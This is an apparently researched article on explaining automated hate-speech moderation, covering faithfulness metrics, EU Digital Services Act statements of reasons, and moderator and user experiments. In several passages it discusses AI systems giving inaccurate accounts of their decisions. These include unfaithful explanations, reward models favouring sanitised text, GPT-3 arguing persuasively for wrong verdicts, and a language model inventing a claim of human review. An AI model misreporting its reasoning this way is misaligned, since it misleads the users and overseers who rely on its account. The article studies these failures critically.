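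These percentages probably make the models look worse than they are, because the benchmark compares bags of words and the explanations are ordinary sentences. In the running example, the written explanation is "The post likens immigrants to parasites, which dehumanises people because of their immigration status". If the reference quotation is "are parasites", the explanation has 14 words, the quotation has two, and they share one, so the overlap is 2 × 1 / (14 + 2), or 12.5%. An entirely correct explanation would land in the middle of the range that Wu and colleagues report. Also, more than half of the reasoning texts and replies are safe, and it's hard to say which phrase should count as evidence that a text is harmless. The Octopus case shows that a guard model can assign the right label but point to the wrong part of the text. It's unclear from the benchmark's averages how often this happens.

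### Taking the evidence away

All of these scores compare a model's evidence with what other readers marked, so they measure plausibility, even when researchers call it something else. Piano and colleagues asked seven people whether the extracted phrases justified calling a prompt malicious. They report the average rating, 2.89 out of 3, as "faithfulness", although the raters saw only the prompt and the phrases.

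A more direct test is to remove the evidence and run the classifier again. The two standard measures, which Rehman and colleagues take from a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, are both differences between scores:

comprehensiveness = score on the full post − score on the post without the evidence

sufficiency = score on the full post − score on the evidence alone

Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's score drops when the evidence is removed from the post. A high value is good because it suggests the classifier relied on those words. Sufficiency measures how much the score changes when everything except the evidence is removed. Despite the name, a low value is good because it suggests the evidence is enough for the decision.

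Suppose the classifier from the running example scores "Immigrants are parasites" at 0.93, "Immigrants" alone at 0.90, and "are parasites" alone at 0.12. The numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Score without it | Score on it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "are parasites" | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03 | 0.93 − 0.12 = 0.81 |
| "Immigrants" | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.93 − 0.12 = 0.81 | 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03 |

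The structured explanation quotes "are parasites", which any reader would accept, but removing those words barely moves the score. Removing "Immigrants" collapses it. The quotation is plausible and unfaithful, and the developer now knows which word to investigate. (The two rows mirror each other because whatever remains after removing one piece of evidence is the other piece.)

Evidence can be correct even when its comprehensiveness is low. In "Immigrants are parasites and vermin", a classifier might react to either insult. Deleting only "parasites" would then leave the score high because "vermin" remains, even though "parasites" alone would have been enough to produce a high score. The score would drop only if both words were deleted.

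The amount of evidence matters too. An explanation that quotes the entire post has a sufficiency of zero and close to the highest possible comprehensiveness, but it helps nobody. Rehman and colleagues therefore always take the five highest-ranked words, which is reasonable for their English and Hindi posts, which average about 19 words. Their Telugu comments average six and a half words, so five words are most of the comment, and their system's very good sufficiency of 0.04 on these comments means little.

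Their Hindi results again show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. Of all the systems they compared, a BERT classifier based on Mathew and colleagues' work, with LIME choosing the words, had the least overlap with the human evidence (a token F1 of 0.28) but the best sufficiency (0.21, where lower is better). The researchers' own system had the highest token F1, 0.43, but a sufficiency of 0.48. It adds words chosen by Llama 3.1, which took no part in the decision, to those extracted from the classifier. Llama's words may seem plausible to a reader, but they're evidence of what moved the score only where the classifier also used them.

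Rehman and colleagues could not run either test on the language models they prompted directly, because a written verdict comes without a probability. Many of the newest explanations come from models prompted this way.

### What a deletion score can't settle

The usual objection to both measures is that deleting words leaves unnatural text. Kamp and colleagues note that this text is often incomplete and ungrammatical, and that models behave irregularly on such input. In the invented example, the classifier might give "are parasites" a low score because the phrase has no subject and resembles nothing in its training data. The drop from 0.93 to 0.12 would then overstate how much "Immigrants" contributed. Researchers sometimes replace the words with a neutral placeholder instead, though a sentence full of placeholders is hardly more natural. In Kamp and colleagues' experiments this gave similar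 scores, so it doesn't seem to solve the problem.

Sufficiency also has no absolute scale. The difference between 0.03 and 0.81 is easy to interpret, but nobody can say whether 0.2 is good. Kamp and colleagues point out that researchers use the measure only to rank extraction methods. They computed it for four models of similar size on six datasets, using evidence marked by people or derived from existing annotations. BERT's averages were positive across the tasks, so it needed the surrounding words for full confidence. ModernBERT's were negative overall, so it was typically more confident when given the evidence alone. Since the evidence was the same for both, the difference came from the models.

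Negative values are easy to produce, though they sound paradoxical. In one of the paper's examples, from a film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" look more positive alone than with the rest of the sentence. Counter speech should also produce negative values, since a good classifier would give "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" a low score and "Polish people are nasty" a high one. Kamp and colleagues therefore suggest reading sufficiency as a measure of how much the context matters. They also found, contrary to their expectations, that evidence with a good sufficiency score wasn't the most useful for training a classifier.

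Deletion tests are still useful for comparing two extraction methods on the same classifier and the same posts, because they can show which method finds the more influential words. A result as extreme as the one in the table also deserves investigation, whatever the scale. But a vendor's claim that its explanations have "a sufficiency of 0.05" means very little unless the vendor also states the model, the posts and the number of quoted words. A platform can avoid the problem by building a model that sees only the evidence when it decides, but that changes the classifier as well as the test.

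### When no word is offensive

Some hateful posts contain no words worth highlighting. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, discuss a joke that compares dark humour to a job because "not everyone gets it". The joke relies on a stereotype that associates racial groups with unemployment. Highlighting "dark", "humour" or "job" would only puzzle a moderator, because the words themselves are innocent. Even an explicit insult can need an explanation. Highlighting "ginger" doesn't tell a moderator who has never seen the word used as a slur that it is aimed at people with red hair.

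An implied statement fills this gap by spelling out, in a short sentence, the belief a reader has to supply for the post to make sense as an attack. Sap and colleagues' dataset contains about 34,000 of them. Most other explainable datasets have nothing similar. Seven of the ten that Vecchi and colleagues list rely mainly on marked words.

Vecchi and colleagues tested whether giving a language model the stereotype improves its written explanations. They had four models explain about 31,000 of Sap and colleagues' posts three times each. The first input contained only the post, the second added whether annotators considered it offensive, and the third also added the target and the stereotype. Crowdworkers then ranked the three explanations for 200 cases.

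Explanations written with the stereotype beat those written from the post alone 61% of the time. For offensive posts, giving the model the stereotype helped (its explanations won 60% of the time), but giving it the verdict that the post was offensive made no difference (48%). The models apparently lacked the implied meaning rather than the verdict.

The preference is weak, however. Workers ranked all three explanations in the expected order in only 23% of cases, compared with 17% for random ranking. The researchers discarded 257 of 600 responses because the workers seemed careless. Their instructions also described a good explanation as one that points out the offensive content, "for example, a stereotype", which favours the version that was given a stereotype written by an annotator. On a real platform, the model has to infer the stereotype itself and may get it wrong.

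The way developers train language models creates a further obstacle. Many use a reward model, which scores candidate answers so that training can favour the better ones. Vecchi and colleagues gave their explanations to two such models. ArmoRM scored the explanation with the stereotype above the one with only the label in 28% of pairs, and URM did so in 23%. Sanitised explanations received 37% more reward on average. A moderation model trained on these scores would learn to write that a post "contains a harmful generalisation" and leave the moderator to work out which one. The researchers' own reward model, HARM, scores the stereotype version higher in 79% of pairs. That is closer to what a moderator needs, but HARM follows the researchers' assumed ranking more strictly than people do, since the crowdworkers preferred that version only 55% of the time.

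Deletion tests help little with implied statements, because the statement isn't in the post to be deleted. Removing "job" from the joke would spoil it and might well lower the score. But the score would fall just as far if the classifier had only memorised a popular joke from its training data, and the explanation about unemployment would read equally well either way.

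## What the person whose post is restricted must be told

In the European Union, Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services (companies that store content for their users) to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" to anyone whose content or account they restrict because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The article lists what the statement must contain. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool that helps users understand decisions and potentially challenge them.

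A platform must give the user a statement when it removes a post, shows it to fewer people, stops payments or suspends an account. This duty applies "regardless of why or how" the platform imposed the restriction, so a classifier's decision needs the same explanation as a moderator's. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content (roughly, spam), to users whose contact details the platform doesn't have, or to orders from authorities.

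When a platform leaves a reported post up, it must tell the person who reported it what it decided and how to contest the decision, but Article 16, which governs such reports, doesn't require the platform to give reasons. Someone who reports "Artists are parasites" may therefore never learn that the policy doesn't protect professions unless they file a formal complaint, which entitles them to a "reasoned decision".

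### Six items, and where they come from

Article 17 lists six items. The table compares them with the structured explanation of "Immigrants are parasites".

| Article 17 requires | Matching fields | What the post alone doesn't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territorial scope and duration | None | Which penalty the platform chose, where it applies and for how long |
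| The facts and circumstances relied on | Evidence span, hate type, target | Whether somebody reported the post, and what else the platform took into account |
| Any use of automated means to detect the content or take the decision | None | Whether software or a person found the post, and which of them decided |
| For illegal content, the legal ground and why it applies | Rule and written sentence, if the classifier applies a law | Which country's law applies |
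| For a breach of the terms, the contractual ground and why it applies | Rule, hate type, target, evidence span, written sentence | Which version of the terms was in force |
| The routes of redress | None | Deadlines, the complaint form, the bodies that can hear the case |

A complete statement might read as follows (the details are invented):

> We permanently removed your post "Immigrants are parasites" throughout the EU on 6 October 2026. Our software found the post without a user report and removed it without human review. The post breaks our rule against dehumanising comparisons because "are parasites" likens people to parasites based on their immigration status, which our policy protects. You can complain to us free of charge until 6 April 2027, take the dispute to a certified settlement body, or go to court.

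Only the third sentence could come from a classifier that sees nothing but the post and the policy. The rest has to come from the platform's records and from fixed text. A language model asked to write the whole statement might invent the missing details, for example by writing "after careful review by our team" when no team had looked at the post. A platform can prevent this by letting the model write only the part about the rule and the post.

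The statement omits the score of 0.93 because Article 17 doesn't require one. The article doesn't mention evidence spans either, but it does require the information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and sufficient for the user to seek redress. For a long post, that's hard to achieve without quoting the offending passage. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the standard has no benchmark or interpretive guidance, which leaves the level of detail to the companies. Arguably, the standard rises as the technology improves, because a platform whose classifier already returns the rule, the target and the quoted words can hardly claim that it couldn't reasonably provide more than a reference to its terms.

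Before the Act, the Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation, a voluntary code, already asked companies to tell users which rule they broke and how to appeal. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) counts the principles among the self-regulatory instruments that most social media platforms have signed. But *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) cites a study of large platforms' transparency reports in which Snapchat fully complied with the 2021 version of the principles, while most others complied only in part. Article 17 is more detailed about automation and, unlike the principles, is binding.

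### What "relied on" means when a model decides

Three of the six items, those covering the facts, the legal ground and the contractual ground, contain the words "relied on". In ordinary language, the reason someone relied on is the one that led to the decision, not just any good reason for it. If a moderator removes "Immigrants are parasites" because of the comparison, she relied on the comparison. The phrase's meaning is less clear when a classifier decides alone.

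On a strict reading, the platform relied on whatever moved the score, so the law would require the stated reasons to be faithful. If the word "Immigrants" alone produced the 0.93, the sample statement is false, because the comparison played no part in the decision.

On a looser reading, the decision is the company's, and the grounds it relies on are those it puts forward and is prepared to defend. The text gives this reading some support. The only facts that the European Parliament and Council spelled out are procedural: whether the decision followed a user's notice or the platform's own investigation and, where strictly necessary, who sent the notice. The item on automation covers the "use made" of automated means, which is different from how they work. A user can also contest a stated ground even if it justifies the decision without describing what caused it.

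The looser reading works well when a moderator has confirmed the decision, because she did rely on the stated ground, even if the classifier reacted to something else. It seems strained when no person was involved, as when one model decides, a second writes the explanation, and no employee reads either output. The company can adopt that explanation as its reason afterwards, but it's hard to say that anyone relied on it when the decision was made. Article 17 doesn't settle the matter or tell platforms how to test whether a model's explanation is faithful.

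Whichever reading is right, an individual appeal can succeed without a faithful explanation. Suppose the classifier also removes "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street" and the statement cites the rule on dehumanising comparisons. The author can point out that the post makes no such comparison, and a competent reviewer will restore it. But neither of them learns that the word "Immigrants" triggered the removal, so the classifier will keep removing harmless posts.

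Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" with due regard to users' fundamental rights. A classifier that removes posts for mentioning immigrants arguably violates this requirement, but statements that misreport why the posts were removed would hide the violation from a regulator.

### Decisions that software takes alone

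The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies because a post by an identifiable person is personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This phrase concerns the system that made the decision, so it comes closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in Article 17 of the Digital Services Act.

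It's hard to tell which moderation decisions are significant enough. Removing one rude comment probably isn't, while suspending an account that someone depends on for a living may well be. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026, after a public consultation. The board doesn't rule out that a recommender system, which chooses and ranks what users see, can make a "decision" under Article 22 by presenting specific content to someone, notably when the consequences for that person can be serious. If ranking can qualify, suspending an account presumably can too.

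The consultation draft of September 2025 also suggested that platforms searching for illegal content on their own initiative should build in safeguards for accuracy and avoid automated decisions with legal effects, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025). The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025), read the draft as requiring moderation tools to respect the Article 22 safeguards "where relevant". The board was concerned about scale because even a small error rate produces many errors on a very large platform, as Mondaq's *Layered approach needed for compliance* explains.

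The Digital Services Act guarantees human involvement only at the complaint stage. Article 20 requires online platforms, except micro and small enterprises, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and software alone may not make them. A classifier can therefore remove a post without anybody looking at it, but the author can get a human-supervised decision by complaining. The author learns of this option from the statement of reasons.

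### A public record of reasons

Online platforms, again except micro and small ones, must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission, after removing personal data. The DSA Transparency Database opened in September 2023 for the largest platforms, and the duty extended to others in February 2024. Every entry follows a fixed form. Kaushal and colleagues counted 33 fields about the content and the decision in January 2024, of which 23 offered predefined values and ten took free text. Platforms record, among other things:

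- the type of restriction and the territory it covers
- whether the ground is illegality or a breach of the platform's terms
- a category, such as violence or protection of minors
- the facts relied on, in up to 5,000 characters of free text
- whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated

Kaushal and colleagues note that the form has no field for redress, although Article 17 requires that information. This matters little to researchers, since a platform probably gives everyone much the same redress text. The database also leaves out the post itself for privacy reasons, which is much more serious because an outsider can see that a platform cited a rule on hate speech but can't check whether the post broke it.

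Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million entries from ten days in November 2023. Most of the text in the field for facts was boilerplate. Google Shopping used the same paragraph, about the kinds of information it considers, in 99.5% of its entries. In 98.5% of its entries, TikTok stated only that the decision followed an own-initiative investigation. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences, one for content and one for accounts. The one for content was "This content was determined to violate terms of use".

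The contractual grounds were often no better. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms whatever the user had done, which is less informative than even a generic explanation that describes the rule. TikTok and Pinterest usually named a subject, such as "Harassment and Bullying" or "Hateful activities", although about a quarter of TikTok's entries cited only its "Community Guidelines". AliExpress was the exception, telling sellers, for example, that they had selected the wrong brand name for a particular product. It also gave specific explanations in about 173,000 of the entries that the researchers found marked as illegal content, so platforms can give detailed reasons at scale, at least for product listings.

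The user may have received a specific statement even when the database entry is vague. A platform could quote the post to its author and leave the quotation out of the database because it contains personal data. But the name of the broken rule isn't personal data, so privacy can't explain why the entry omits it.

Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of entries gave a breach of the platform's terms as the ground, and only 0.2% gave illegality. The ground and the category are separate fields, so an entry can cite the platform's terms and still have a specific category such as violence. Ranucci and colleagues confuse the two when they treat the 99.8% as the share of entries in a catch-all category. The figure shows that companies prefer to enforce their own rules instead of interpreting national law. Kaushal and colleagues consider this a problem for legal certainty because a company can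 change its terms unilaterally.

The form may encourage vagueness. Ranucci and colleagues examined its 17 categories, of which 14 name a kind of harm and three are catch-alls. One catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and goods the platform doesn't allow, which overlap with the specific categories. A platform can truthfully choose this catch-all for any post that breaks a rule in its terms. But no specific category fits a rule that isn't about harm, such as a requirement for sellers to verify their identity.

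To estimate the extent of this problem, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to match 447 policy documents from 31 large services to the categories. That catch-all received 21.4% of the assignments, more than any other category. This is weak evidence, since one of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with only 30% of the model's assignments to specific categories. The overlap in the published form is better evidence, and anyone can verify it. Ranucci and colleagues propose a mandatory field for the kind of rule enforced and want some of the optional fields to become mandatory. Adding fields for the target and the hate type would go further than their proposal, but the platform would have to establish both for every post it restricts as hate speech.

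### Conflicting accounts of automation

Platforms do not reliably state whether software took a decision, though this should be the easiest part of a statement to get right. They only need to check their own logs and don't have to explain what went on inside the model. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million entries that eight large social networks submitted in the first 100 days and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with the worst problems at X.

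The problems persisted after the Commission standardised the separate transparency reports that platforms publish. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared those reports with 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. X marked nearly all its entries as not automated, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but classified none of their database entries as fully automated. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative to enforce its terms on user content, but the database contained only 170,000.

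Different definitions may explain some of this. A company might call a decision "partly automated" in one place because a person had set the threshold, and "automated" in another because nobody had read the post. The difference matters to the person who wrote the post because it determines whether a complaint would lead to the first human review of the case.

The transparency reports must also include indicators of accuracy, which are easy to misunderstand. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for moderating user content, but a recall of 0.15%. Recall is the share of actual violations that a system catches, so this figure, taken literally, means the software missed nearly all of them. Both figures can be true, because a system that flags almost nothing is right about nearly every harmless post, and most posts are harmless. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, presumably rounded, and a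 recall of 52%. None of these figures measures whether the stated reasons were correct.

National authorities or, for the largest platforms, the Commission can investigate and sanction platforms that fail to submit statements. Kaushal and colleagues say that low reporting can signal wider transparency problems, and cite the proceedings that the Commission opened against X in December 2023 as an example. By 2026, according to Trujillo and colleagues, several formal proceedings against major platforms involved alleged failures of transparency. That is a broader charge than sending users inadequate reasons. Kaushal and colleagues could not say whether templates satisfy the requirement to be clear and specific, and they called for more research.

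### Complaints and reversals

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) reported that users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

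A 30% reversal rate on appeal does not mean that platforms make mistakes in 30% of all their decisions, because people who appeal are a selected group. They noticed the restriction, cared enough to complain and, in many cases, believed they had done nothing wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them by mistake. If 30 of the 50 people whose posts were wrongly removed complain, along with 70 of the other 950, and the reviewers judge every case correctly, the platform reverses 30% of the contested decisions even though only 5% of its removals were mistakes.

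Selection can also hide errors. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 removals were mistakes, but the statements were so vague that only 30 of those 400 authors saw grounds to complain. If 70 of the 600 authors whose posts were correctly removed also complain, the reversal rate is again 30%, even though the error rate is 40%. Better statements might raise the reversal rate by showing wronged users what to dispute, or lower it if more authors whose posts did break the rules decide to appeal. Experiments on how users respond to explanations can reveal more about these effects than the totals can.

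Those totals probably cover a small minority of decisions. Eight social networks alone filed 630 million database entries in six months, while the 165 million appeals cover all platforms over two years. Still, the reversals show that platforms themselves would not defend a very large number of the disputed decisions.

The 52% figure comes from an even less typical group, since these users had to find a certified body and pursue a dispute, perhaps after the platform had already rejected their complaint. Cost should deter few users, because Article 21 makes the procedure free or nearly free for them, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The bodies can't impose a binding settlement, so "overturned" means that an independent reviewer disagreed with the platform, and the post may not have gone back up.

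Neither figure shows whether the statement of reasons was right. A reviewer might keep "Immigrants are parasites" off the platform but find that the statement named the wrong rule. The reversal rate would not include this error, because the decision would stand. Platforms could easily count how often reviewers uphold a restriction on a different ground from the one the platform gave the user. That number would be more useful for judging explanations than the reversal rate.

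## How moderators and users respond to explanations

Researchers can also judge an explanation by what people do after reading it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) states that explanations should help moderators judge content faster, more accurately and more consistently. The evidence for these three effects is uneven.

### An experiment with professional moderators

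The best evidence on speed comes from the 2024 experiment by Calabrese and colleagues with 25 Snapchat moderators. All had experience with abusive language, and none were new hires. Each judged 2,400 posts from PLEAD, deciding only whether each post violated the platform's policy. They saw 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with a generic explanation of the rule, and 800 with a structured explanation shown as labelled highlights in the post.

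The order of the three settings varied between moderators, and each block of 800 posts appeared in every setting equally often, so an easy block could not favour one setting. The moderators knew the platform was recording their times.

The researchers used explanations based on human annotations instead of a classifier's output. The best model then available made so many mistakes that the test would have measured those instead of the value of the format. To keep the task realistic, they made one explanation in five wrong. One post in ten broke no rule but came with an explanation claiming that it did, and another one in ten was hateful but came with a wrong explanation. For example, they deleted the tag that marked "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult in "Women like me are scum? Shut up".

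The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, and generic explanations saved nothing.

| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s (not significant) | −1.34 s |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
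| Used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Used them only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Ignored them | 3 | 2 |

The time saved would let one moderator judge about 1,710 posts instead of 1,590 over eight hours of uninterrupted reviewing. Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations.

The result for generic explanations makes sense because these moderators already know the policy and learn nothing from reading it again. Someone who has just learned the policy might benefit more.

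### How far the result goes

Three of the 25 moderators slowed down with structured explanations, and all three had seen that setting first. One of them also reported ignoring the explanations. Two of the nine moderators who began with structured explanations were faster with them, compared with seven of the other 16, none of whom slowed down. Almost half of the 25 said that the posts differed from the ones they usually review, so they were probably slow at the start regardless of the setting.

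Practice therefore distorts the individual results. Some moderators who seemed to slow down were only warming up, and some who seemed to speed up may just have got used to the posts. The average should be less distorted, because each setting came first eight or nine times. But the statistical model behind it gives each moderator a separate baseline speed and assumes that explanations affect everyone equally, so the reported margin of ±0.32 seconds is probably too narrow as a guide to how another team would respond.

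A bigger problem is the accuracy of the explanations. Moderators complained about errors even though four in five explanations were right, a far higher share than the best model in the 2022 paper achieved. Calabrese and colleagues tested only one error rate, so their data don't show how many explanations would have to be wrong before checking them cancelled out the 1.34 seconds saved. Today's models may well do better than the one from 2022, but a platform would have to measure that on its own policy and posts.

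The unchanged accuracy is also limited evidence that explanations don't mislead moderators. Every explanation claimed a violation, so a moderator who believed a wrong explanation of a hateful post would still reach the right verdict. Misleading explanations could reduce accuracy only on the 80 harmless posts in each setting. For the same reason, the experiment could not test whether a bad explanation would persuade a moderator to leave hate speech up.

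"Accuracy" here also means agreement with PLEAD's crowdsourced labels, so a professional moderator who disagrees with a label may be right. Without explanations, the moderators' scores ranged from 73% to 92%.

The moderators said that slang, unknown symbols and missing cultural context most often left them unsure in their regular work. Highlighting an unfamiliar word doesn't explain it, so Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free text for difficult posts, which they expect to improve accuracy but not speed. But free text can contain arguments for the wrong verdict.

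### Arguments for the wrong answer

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to write explanations for 100 tweets from the HateXplain dataset. The original annotators had agreed unanimously on half of the tweets and split on the other half. For each tweet, GPT-3 wrote one explanation of why it was hateful and another of why it wasn't, regardless of its label in the dataset.

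The researchers then recruited 2,400 crowdworkers and showed each a single tweet, with or without explanations. The crowdworkers rated how hateful the tweet was from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The table gives the average ratings.

| Label in the dataset | No explanation | "Why it is hateful" | "Why it is not hateful" | Both explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
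| Hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

When an explanation supported the wrong label, people rated harmless tweets 0.48 points more hateful and hateful tweets 0.39 points less hateful. Both shifts were statistically significant. Ratings of the hateful tweets shifted even though people gave the "not hateful" explanations an average of only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

One tweet suggested banning the Nazis before worrying about what its author was tweeting. GPT-3's argument for the label "hateful" was that the tweet downplays the severity of Nazi ideology, which is close to the opposite of what it says. Two of the three people who saw no explanation rated the tweet as not hateful, while two of the three others who read GPT-3's argument rated it as hateful, although those three gave the argument only 2 out of 5 for persuasiveness. Six people are too few to support a conclusion, but this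 is an example of the cases behind the averages.

Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but this figure is weaker evidence. Three people judged each tweet after reading an explanation, and three others judged it without one. The tweet counted as misclassified if the two majorities disagreed. With so few people per tweet and so many disputed tweets, some majorities would have differed even without explanations. Comparing two groups that saw no explanations would have shown how many.

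Wang and colleagues recommend showing both explanations side by side, which brought the average ratings back almost exactly to where they had been. When they had GPT-3 reason step by step, its arguments for the wrong answer had little effect (0.09 and 0.15 points, neither significant). They suspect that for some tweets GPT-3 had to fabricate reasoning so convoluted that readers noticed.

A pair of step-by-step explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received one didn't scroll to the end. Reading 173 words takes about 40 seconds at an ordinary pace, while Snapchat's moderators reviewed a whole post in 18 seconds.

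### Why the two groups may differ

Training probably helps professionals recognize bad explanations better than crowdworkers do. Moderators apply a policy they know well, while the crowdworkers had to rate how hateful a tweet was using a one-sentence definition of hate. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a short definition did not make annotators agree more, so an explanation could still easily sway people who have only that to go on. Calabrese and colleagues also cite research finding that non-professionals often change their minds about whether a post is toxic even when they receive no new information.

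But the experiments differed in other ways. The Snapchat moderators saw hundreds of explanations and had time to notice that some were wrong, while each crowdworker saw one or two. The original annotators had disagreed on half of Wang and colleagues' tweets. Highlighting only marks words, while GPT-3's sentences supplied an interpretation of them. Giving professionals wrong free-text explanations of disputed posts would show how much of the difference is due to training. Until somebody does that, a platform would be rash to assume that wrong explanations won't mislead its moderators.

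### Relying too much on the explanation

People over-rely on a model when they accept wrong output that they could have corrected. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled, preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this over-reliance. The task was answering questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moderation, but the direction matches what Wang and colleagues found.

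An inconsistency in an explanation, such as naming "artists" as a protected group, gives a moderator a clue that something went wrong. Training a model to write smoother explanations without improving its decisions could remove that clue and leave the error.

*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) studied people who used language models to label data without known correct answers. Participants who saw the model's explanations agreed more with its labels, and therefore with one another. Consistency is therefore a poor measure of success for moderation, because moderators who all accept the same wrong explanation will also make consistent decisions.

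The paper also argues that explanations often fail to prevent over-reliance because people skip the check when it seems to take more effort than it is worth. Checking a written explanation against a text takes a lot of effort. This supports using short structured explanations, since a moderator can see at a glance whether "are parasites" refers to immigrants. The paper favours "cognitive forcing", which means designing the task so that people have to think about the explanation before they accept it. A platform could, for example, ask moderators for their own verdict first, but this would probably take longer than the 1.34 seconds that the explanation saves.

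### Sparing moderators the worst of it

Explanations might also make moderation less distressing. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), 283 crowdworkers stood in for moderators and judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. One group saw only the tweets, while a second also saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as important to the classifier.

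Participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, before and after the task. The total rose by 3.4 points without explanations and by 1.7 with highlights, a small to moderate effect (Cohen's d of −0.31, or about a third of a standard deviation). The researchers suggest that people could look at the few highlighted words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, the smaller rise comes from reading less, but the Snapchat moderators had stressed that they still needed to read the whole post for context.

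A third group saw a counterfactual explanation, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier no longer flagged. After the task, the group's agreement with biased statements about Asian countries had risen by an average of 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the group without explanations (d = 0.34). In one case the edit only removed a hashtag, and the classifier then accepted the tweet, though it still insulted Chinese people. The researchers think such examples may have made the remaining content look acceptable.

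Both findings are tentative, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.023 in a study that compared three groups on five measures. Some comparisons would reach that level by chance. The hashtag case is still instructive because the explanation was accurate about the classifier. Removing the hashtag did change its decision. That would help the developer see that the classifier had missed the insult, but the moderator saw a hateful tweet presented as harmless.

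### Useful without being faithful

People wrote the annotations behind the explanations in the Snapchat experiment, and in Wang and colleagues' study GPT-3 generated arguments for whichever verdict the researchers requested. Neither study therefore had a classifier's decision for the explanations to be faithful to, but the researchers could still measure speed, preference and persuasion. A vendor can likewise truthfully report that moderators like its explanations and work faster with them, even if the explanations have nothing to do with how its classifier decides.

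A persuasive explanation for a wrong decision can harm more than the post in question. Suppose a language model justifies the flag on "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street" by writing that the post "implies immigrants are displacing local businesses". If a moderator accepts this explanation, the platform records the decision as confirmed by a person. If the platform then trains its next classifier on confirmed decisions, the post becomes one more example that trains it to flag posts containing the word "Immigrants".

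### How users take a removal

Most research on users comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate communities that each have their own rules, and often remove posts without telling the author. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. About 42% hadn't noticed the removal until the survey invitation arrived. Around 60% disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. The most common theme in the written answers was not understanding why their post was removed.

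About 40% of the users said they had received an explanation. These users were more likely to consider the removal fair (with a coefficient of 0.384, in standard deviations) and slightly more likely to expect to post in the community again (0.088). Among them, people who learned something new from the explanation considered the removal fairer. Whether they thought a person or a bot had sent it made no significant difference. Jhaver and colleagues suggest this is because human moderators often paste in prewritten text too.

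However, users who said they had read the community's rules before posting were less likely to consider the removal fair (a coefficient of −0.314). Knowing the rules apparently gives people more grounds to object. Some users complained that the rules were vague, and others said moderators had removed their posts even though they had followed the rules.

These findings are correlations based on self-reports. Moderators may explain clear-cut removals more often, and communities that explain their decisions may also treat people better in other ways. The researchers didn't check whether the removals were justified, and didn't think they could as outsiders to the communities. Higher fairness ratings may therefore come partly from people who accepted removals they should have contested.

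### What users do next

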